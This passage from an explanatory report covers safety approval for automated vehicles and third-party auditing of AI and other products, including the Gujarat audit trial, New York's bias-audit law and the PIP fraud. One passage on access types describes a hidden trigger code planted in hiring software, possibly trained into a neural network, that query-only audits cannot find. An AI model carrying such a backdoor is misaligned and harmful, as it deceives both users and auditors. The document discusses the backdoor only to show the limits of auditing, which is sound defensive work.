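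*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that the mileage calculation ignores everything else people know about a car. Engineers take precautions when they build one, so they already have some confidence in its safety, and the useful question is how much driving adds to it. Suppose they are 90% sure that a car is as safe as human drivers, and believe that otherwise it is twice as dangerous. The chance of driving 50 million miles without a death is 58% if the car is as safe as human drivers and 34% if it is twice as dangerous, so a clean record raises their confidence to 94%. If they had started at 50%, it would reach only 63%. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. Most of the confidence has to come from evidence gathered before the car goes on the road, which the other parts of the UN approach are meant to provide.

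### The parts of the UN approach

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the main elements: a safety management system, three kinds of testing, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment. The approval as a whole is a conformity assessment, but its parts serve different purposes.

| Part | Instrument | Gap it fills | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
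| Audit of the safety management system | Conformity assessment of the organisation | Tests cover today's version; the audit covers how the company will handle the next one | Whether this car drives safely |
| Review of the safety case | Validation | Connects separate results to a claim about safety in use | Hazards that nobody thought of |
| Simulation | Verification, stress testing and sensitivity analysis | Rare and dangerous situations, in large numbers | Errors in the simulator |
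| Track tests | Verification and stress testing | Real brakes, tyres and sensors under controlled conditions | Anything outside a short list of scenarios |
| Road tests | Validation | Road users whose behaviour no tester scripted | Rare events |
| Monitoring in service | Continuing validation | Rare events, and changes since approval | Nothing in principle, but it may find a hazard only after someone is hurt |

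The EU has used a similar combination since 2022 for vehicles that drive themselves in a set area, on a fixed route or in a car park. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the details.

#### The audit

The manufacturer must show that it has working processes for design, testing, fault tracking and updates, and that it audits them internally. The authority then issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It can check the manufacturer at any time and must withdraw the certificate if a major failing is left unaddressed. The manufacturer can then lose its vehicle approvals too. The audit provides evidence about the organisation, as EN 18286 does for AI providers.

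#### The safety case

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. It says the UN rules emphasise this argument instead of prescribing a single performance figure.

For a driverless shuttle in a business park, the top claim might be that it is no more dangerous than a shuttle with a human driver. Narrower claims support it, such as that the shuttle detects pedestrians in rain and stops safely if a camera fails. Each claim needs its own evidence. If a reviewer found that all the rain tests took place in daylight, the argument would have a gap, even if the shuttle had passed every test.

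Under the EU rules, the authority spot-checks whether the argument is logical and whether the vehicle's functions implement it. The manufacturer must ensure that the vehicle does not increase risk overall compared with manual driving, and that it does not increase risk in any safety-relevant scenario. A car that prevented many motorway deaths but hit more cyclists at junctions might meet the first requirement but would fail the second.

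The regulation suggests an overall limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though a manufacturer can justify another measure. At an average of 30 miles an hour, this is one death per 300 million miles, just under a third of the American rate. To show by driving alone that a vehicle meets the limit, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death.

#### Track and road tests

The tests need far less driving because testers deliberately create difficult situations. On the track, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h and a dummy cyclist at 15 km/h. The car must not brake hard for a manhole cover, since needless emergency stops cause crashes too. Testers also disable components to see whether the car stops itself safely. On the road, they check how it handles roundabouts, roadworks and a police officer directing traffic.

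The authority chooses which combinations of speed, position and road curvature to test. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to a known test, as a bank might tune its balance sheet to a published stress scenario. But nobody can test every combination, so the manufacturer has to show by other means that the car is safe in the untested ones.

Interoperability matters when a car depends on outside equipment, such as sensors in a building that may help guide it during automated valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the manufacturer to ensure that information from such equipment is available, compatible and secure.

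### Why the simulator needs its own validation

Suppose a simulated car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. The simulated brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, so it stops in about 12 metres. If the real road is wet and the true figure is 5, the car needs about 19 metres and hits the pedestrian. (Both distances exclude reaction time.) Even if the simulation were run a million times, every run would show a safe stop, because each would use the same wrong braking figure.

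For this reason, the European Commission requires manufacturers to examine the simulator with several of the same instruments they use on the car. They verify its code and estimate its numerical errors. They use sensitivity analysis to find the parameters that affect the results most, which in this example would include the grip of the road, and measure those with particular care. Then they validate the simulator by comparing its results with physical tests. Finally, they estimate the remaining uncertainty and allow a safety margin for it. The authority can then rely on the simulator within a defined range of conditions, though even there simulation cannot replace the required physical tests.

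Manufacturers can also run hybrid tests, in which a real car drives on a track while a computer supplies virtual traffic. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) argues that regulators need facilities for such tests, because three earlier UN regulations accept virtual tests only if physical tests at the same facility validate them. Hybrid tests can also include more vehicles than the testing organisation owns.

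Close agreement between simulation and reality is not enough to support a safety claim. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of research on the differences between the two, points out that the conclusion also depends on which scenarios the testers selected, how they decided whether a run had passed, and what they left untested. For example, one procedure of the European consumer programme Euro NCAP permits simulations with idealised perception. Such a simulation can show whether the car reacts well to a cyclist it has detected, but not whether it would detect the cyclist.

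A more serious criticism is that simulator assessments rely largely on what manufacturers report about themselves. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) finds this in the five approaches it compares, including the EU's. The weakness is greater when a supplier provides part of the simulator and the manufacturer cannot fully examine that part. The EU authority may run physical tests to check the complete simulator, but the regulation does not require it to. A better rule would require the authority to choose a few physical tests after the manufacturer has submitted its predictions for them, so that the manufacturer could not adjust the simulator to fit the results.

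### When do the UN rules take effect?

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, in two votes under two treaties. They require an automated system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

UN Regulation No. 185 is part of a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets a car approved in one member country can sell it in the others without further checks. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

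Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contains the same requirements for members of a 1998 agreement, which include the United States, Canada and China. Members do not have to recognise one another's approvals. According to a notice from the US road safety agency, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (NHTSA, 2026), each member is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text, but can decline if it explains why. China is writing a more detailed national regulation based on the global regulation.

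The rules will take effect before governments agree on how to apply them. Guidance on the evidence manufacturers should supply could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Some governments wanted it sooner, while others thought a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations. The first applicants may therefore have to work out with their approval authority what evidence is enough.

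The current text may not handle "end-to-end" systems well. In these systems, one AI model does the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to deciding when to turn. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a Japanese proposal from October on such systems, which can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps. But if one hits a cyclist, investigators may be unable to tell whether it failed to see the cyclist or misjudged their speed. A safety case normally relies on separate evidence for perception and decision-making, and an end-to-end system may not clearly separate the two. Japan suggests identifying the issues first and amending the rules later.

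The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but calls them the beginning of a framework and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

### Approval before sale or self-certification?

In the EU, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it can sell a driverless vehicle. Until recently, it could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. In March 2026, the European Commission moved to lift this limit, but only for automated valet parking. These cars may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. Valet parking is a sensible place to start because parking garages are small and predictable, and slow cars can stop quickly.

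American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve models before sale, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. The federal standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection. NHTSA has studied how 81 of them could apply to new designs, such as cars without a steering wheel. A car can meet every standard on brakes and airbags even if no one outside the company has checked whether it gives way to cyclists.

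NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will accept comments until at least July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety management, safety cases and test methods. American companies may therefore prepare much the same evidence as European ones, but without having to persuade an authority before launch.

Approval before sale delays vehicles that might be safer than human drivers, and an authority that has never seen a large fleet operate has to rely on predictions. Self-certification lets companies gather real-world evidence sooner, but it exposes the public to the risk that the vehicles prove unsafe. This approach works best where regulators learn of failures quickly. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, and in 2026 it sought to renew that requirement for three years in a streamlined form. The EU also requires manufacturers to report without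 delay any crash that causes injury or serious damage, and to report every year on whether the vehicle performs as well as it did in the original assessment.

### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

A large fleet eventually produces the evidence that test cars could not. How much it proves depends on the outcome being counted. Take an invented fleet that has driven 100 million miles:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Recorded by the fleet | Fleet's rate relative to humans (95% interval) |
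|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with an injury | 100 | 40 | 0.40 (0.29 to 0.54) |
| Deaths | 1.09 | 0 | 0 (0 to 3.4) |

The company could fairly claim to have reduced injury crashes by between 46% and 71%, but the same record is compatible with a death rate more than three times that of human drivers. Injury crashes can fall while deaths rise if, for instance, the cars avoid many minor collisions at junctions but occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian at high speed.

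The interval accounts for chance but not for a poor choice of comparison. If the fleet avoids difficult roads and doesn't run in heavy snow, human drivers in the same places and hours might have had only 60 injury crashes. The reduction would then be 33%, with an interval from 9% to 52%. A comparison with police records can instead make the fleet look worse than it is, because people often don't report minor crashes to the police, whereas an automated car records its own.

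It also matters which human drivers the car is compared with. The average crash rate includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car that only matches it would fall short of the UN's "competent" driver. The UN's standard is better for a machine that will replace careful drivers as well as reckless ones, but police forces don't keep separate crash statistics for competent drivers.

The operator usually knows most about where and when its cars drove, and has an interest in the result. Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from a list of reported crashes unless they also know the miles driven. An operator that wants people to believe its comparison should publish every crash, along with its mileage by road type, area and time of day, so that independent researchers can try other benchmarks. It should also separate the data by software version, since a good record from last year's version may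 be weak evidence of how safe the current one is.

Regulators could learn faster by counting near misses. GlobalAutoRegs describes research that the European Commission presented in October on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance between vehicles distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88, and the time left before a collision did so with an AUC of 0.83. Regulators could use these measures to spot a problem before anyone is hurt. However, a measure developed from human driving might make a car look dangerous if it follows others closely because it reacts faster than a person. Regulators would therefore need to check that the link with crashes also holds for automated vehicles.

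### What carries over to other AI?

An automated vehicle has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it is built for. The EU rules require the manufacturer to define it by such things as weather, light, road type and area. The car must recognise when it is about to leave those conditions and bring itself to a safe stop. Software for ranking job applicants could work similarly, passing an application to a recruiter without a score if the CV is badly scanned or lists an unfamiliar qualification. The company would have to state the software's limits precisely enough to test whether it stays within them.

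General-purpose models are harder to confine to a defined domain because they have no single intended use. A developer can define a domain for one product, such as a chatbot that only answers questions about train times, but not for the underlying model.

Harms that can be counted are even rarer. People notice a collision, but the hospital never sees how the nurses it rejected would have performed. The hospital could get some evidence by having recruiters interview a random sample of low-ranked applicants, much as a track test creates situations that would seldom occur on their own.

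The hospital could get a human baseline from the trial suggested earlier, in which senior nurses rank applications without seeing the software's order. The nurses may disagree with one another, which would help show how much accuracy it is reasonable to expect. For a sepsis model, the natural baseline is how early doctors recognise the condition without it. If a system does something no person did before, such as scoring every patient every 15 minutes, the hospital has to compare its own results with and without the system.

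The safety case does not depend on any of these advantages, so developers of other AI systems can adopt it directly. A safety case requires them to state their claims, the evidence that supports each step and the assumptions that connect them. But where there is no external baseline like the human driver, developers must also choose what counts as safe enough, as they do in a safety framework for a general-purpose model.

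## Does independent checking make the results more reliable?

Independent checking works best when the company being checked can't choose or pay the checker. The best evidence comes from pollution audits of factories in India, where a new way of hiring auditors cut false reports by about 80%. There is less evidence on AI audits, and it is less encouraging. Under New York City's law on hiring software, few employers publish an audit, and the city missed most of the problems that a second reviewer found in the published audits.

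Outside assessors don't share the provider's interest in passing, because they can collect the same fee whatever the result. But an assessor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to please the provider. Even an assessor without that incentive may see too little of the software to judge it, or may not know how to test it.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent the results to the state regulator. The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

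Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants in two industrial regions. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of the work.
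3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of those plants to check whether the auditors' reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it would usually cost to take all the measurements, so auditors probably invented some of them.

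Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut this by about 80%. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement, because fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was slight, so a plant just over the limit risked little if its auditor reported honestly. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few extreme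 readings, and falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1%.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on one another. A plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the audits, and a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor more work without random assignment.

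Re-checking only some audits can still deter cheating. If an auditor falsifies ten reports and each has a 20% chance of being re-checked, the chance that at least one is re-checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

### How far does this apply to AI?

AI audits involve much the same conflict of interest. In every third-party audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Providers also pay the notified bodies that assess them under the AI Act, and large developers will hire their own auditors under the new Illinois law. The trial is good evidence that this arrangement can corrupt an audit, although it covered only one industry in one state for two years.

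The remedy is harder to apply to AI, because pollution has agreed units and standard measurement methods. A college and an auditor who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. Two honest auditors of the ranking software could choose different CVs and metrics and reach opposite conclusions, so a disagreement wouldn't show that either had cheated. To deal with this, a regulator could repeat the first auditor's tests on the same version of the software to check whether the figures were genuine, and run new tests to check whether the auditor had chosen tests that flattered the software.

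An honest report also has to have consequences. The worst polluters in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. New York City's law on hiring software has no comparable penalty for an employer whose software gets a bad result.

### Bias audits in New York City

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It applies to employers that use software to replace or substantially assist human decisions on hiring or promotion. They must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that the software is in use.

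The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is the share of its members that the software selects, divided by the highest share for any group. If the software shortlists 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits on the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

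The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use such software, and those that do can largely decide for themselves whether the law covers it. Software falls outside the law if, for example, recruiters give its score less weight than some other criterion and don't let it overrule their own conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 thought the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

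Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study indicated that many such tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. A poor result could help a rejected applicant sue, so an employer's lawyers may consider a fine the smaller risk.

Selective publication can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and half get good results. If 40 of the 50 with good results publish them, but only two of the 50 with bad results do, the public will see 42 audits, 95% of them favourable.

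Auditors may also have little access to the software they audit. Most employers rent it from another company, and usually neither the employer nor the auditor can examine the model or its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules specify what an audit must report, but not how the auditor should get access, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

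In December 2025 the New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. The city department responsible had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints to find violations, yet 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

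### A certified fraud

PIP, a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with unapproved silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, was certifying its quality system. PIP became insolvent after the fraud came to light in 2010, so women with the implants sued TÜV Rheinland.

One of the patients claimed €40,000 in the German courts. She argued that an inspection of PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud, according to Brick Court Chambers. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU law at the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. They did have to act if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. The law firm Bristows adds that the directive didn't make notified bodies directly liable to patients, which left compensation to national courts.

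A French appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, so about 1,700 women faced having to repay compensation (Medical Xpress, 2018). France's highest court overturned that decision in 2018, ruling that "vigilance" was an obligation and could require surprise visits. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold the company liable. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the case involved more than 13,000 women, and the judges found an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP had bought and the number of implants it had made.

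In May 2021 a Paris appeal court found the German certifier TÜV Rheinland negligent in the PIP breast implant case (Euronews, *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court*, 2021). Later awards to a group of 13 victims averaged €16,555 (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). In 2024 France's highest court held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

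TÜV Rheinland's lawyer argued that the company was taking the blame for PIP's wrongdoing. In the separate criminal case, France's highest court recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*. This is compatible with the finding of negligence, because PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, but TÜV Rheinland could have discovered the deception by comparing two numbers.

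The scandal helped bring about tougher European rules on medical devices, according to the Jersey Evening Post. In 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits, and the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made such visits compulsory at least once every five years.

The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies includes periodic audits but doesn't require any to be unannounced. A dishonest provider could submit one model for assessment and sell another. To detect this, an assessor could obtain a customer's copy and compare its digital fingerprint, a code calculated from the file, with that of the assessed version. If customers can only use the model over the internet, the assessor could send identical inputs to both versions and compare the outputs.

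### Outside testers in Singapore

A Singapore pilot shows how much outside testers depend on a company's cooperation, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations with generative AI applications, most of them already in use. The applications included an airport chatbot and a tool for screening job candidates. Testers checked the screening tool with impact ratios like those used in New York.

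The organisers didn't ask for the test results, so the pilot provides evidence about the obstacles to testing but not whether testing made the applications more reliable. AI Verify Foundation (2025) reports that 13 of the 17 pairs struggled to find or create suitable test data. In five cases, confidentiality, privacy or security rules hindered testing and sometimes restricted access to the application itself. In four cases, testers couldn't trace in enough detail what happened inside the application.

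Many of the exercises took 50 to 100 hours of work, and most testers used only a few hundred test cases. Even if a system passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. That might be acceptable for an internal helpdesk but not for an application that summarises patients' records.

Specialist testers can also make mistakes. In a guest article in the pilot's report, the co-founder of one testing firm writes that it takes about 10,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The correct figure is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%. A client who relied on the lower figure would be far too confident in a clean result.

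The hospital case in the pilot shows why access to an application's intermediate steps matters. Changi General Hospital uses an application that extracts facts from medical reports and recommends how to monitor the patient. The testing firm, Softserve, could see the intermediate steps as well as the final output, so it checked whether the application had extracted the right facts and whether the recommendation followed from them under medical guidelines. Comparing only the recommendation with a doctor's answer would miss an error if the application misread the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report but happened to recommend the right follow-up.

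### What different kinds of access can show

Auditors distinguish between access to a system's answers, to the model's internals, and to the documents and people behind it. For the ranking software, each would support different conclusions:

| Access | What an assessor could do | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit CVs that differ in one detail; measure the error rate on a chosen sample | Causes of failures; rare triggers; whether customers get the same version |
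| Model internals | Calculate which small changes affect the score most; trace intermediate steps; retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities | Where the training data came from; how recruiters use the ranking |
| Documents and staff | Find out how the company chose its data and thresholds, and which tests it dropped | Anything the records leave out or falsify |

Queries can reveal a fault even if the assessor doesn't know how the model works, but they can't rule out one that someone has hidden on purpose. Suppose an engineer has secretly programmed the software to give the top score to any CV containing a particular ten-character code. If each character is one of 26 letters or ten digits, there are 36¹⁰ possible codes, about 3.7 million billion. At a million queries a second, trying them all would take more than a century.

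An assessor who can read the software's code might find that trigger in an afternoon. If the engineer had trained it into a neural network instead, even full access to the model might not reveal it, but the training records or a colleague might. Documents are weak evidence if the company may be lying, as in the PIP case, unless the assessor can check them against something the company doesn't control. These kinds of access are therefore most useful together.

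#### Protecting secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without paying to develop it and can remove its safeguards. Training data may contain personal information, and an auditor may also work for a competitor. Some testers in the Singapore pilot also didn't want to reveal too much about their methods, especially for red teaming.

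One solution is to let the auditor test the model where it is hosted. In at least two of the Singapore cases, the company gave the tester access to a staging environment, a separate copy of the system set up for testing. An auditor can also write an analysis program for the developer to run and receive only the results. The weights then never leave the developer's computers, and a contract can forbid the auditor from disclosing anything confidential.

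These arrangements protect the developer better than the auditor, because the auditor's tests run on machines that the developer controls. The auditor can partly protect itself by holding back some tests until the last day and writing new ones for each audit. The contract should also allow the auditor to publish what access the developer refused. The graded assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would give auditors a standard way to report this.

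### Which remedies would help most?

Participants in the Singapore pilot wanted an accreditation framework for testing, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Accreditation is the natural remedy for incompetence, since an accreditation body could test candidates with planted faults, but it does little about the conflict of interest. The auditors in Gujarat were officially certified when they filed false reports, and TÜV Rheinland was an officially designated notified body.

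Assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund addresses the conflict of interest directly. Combined with re-checks, it is also the remedy with the best evidence, which comes from the Gujarat trial. For AI, the main difficulty is finding enough qualified auditors to assign, especially while notified bodies are scarce. A specialist in facial recognition may know little about credit models, so a regulator would have to choose at random among auditors with the right expertise. Complex systems also take time to learn, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

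Liability gives assessors a reason to refuse a bad product, and it compensates victims. But it is slow. French courts were still deciding PIP cases 14 years after the scandal broke. Liability also does little about harms that people don't notice, such as an unfair ranking. If damages could be very large, assessors may protect themselves by narrowing what they examine and qualifying every conclusion.

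A public testing body has no client to please and may find it easier to persuade developers to share secrets, as the UK's AI Security Institute has done. But public bodies can still lack skill or attention, so their work needs re-checking too. The New York City department, for example, had no commercial reason to overlook problems in the published audits, but it found only one.

The UK government plans to develop a private market for third-party AI assurance. More firms would ease the shortage of assessors, and competition would probably lower prices. In Gujarat, however, competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly, because the plants wanted a favourable report more than an accurate one. A market works better when the buyer needs accurate results, as a hospital group does when it commissions its own test of the ranking software before signing a contract. Several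 hospital groups could share the cost of such a test.

Regulators could start with two measures that are cheaper than assigning every auditor. They could re-check a random sample of audits and publish how often the re-checks confirm each auditor's figures. They could also require companies to register each audit when commissioning it, so that an employer who paid for an audit and never published it would have to explain why.
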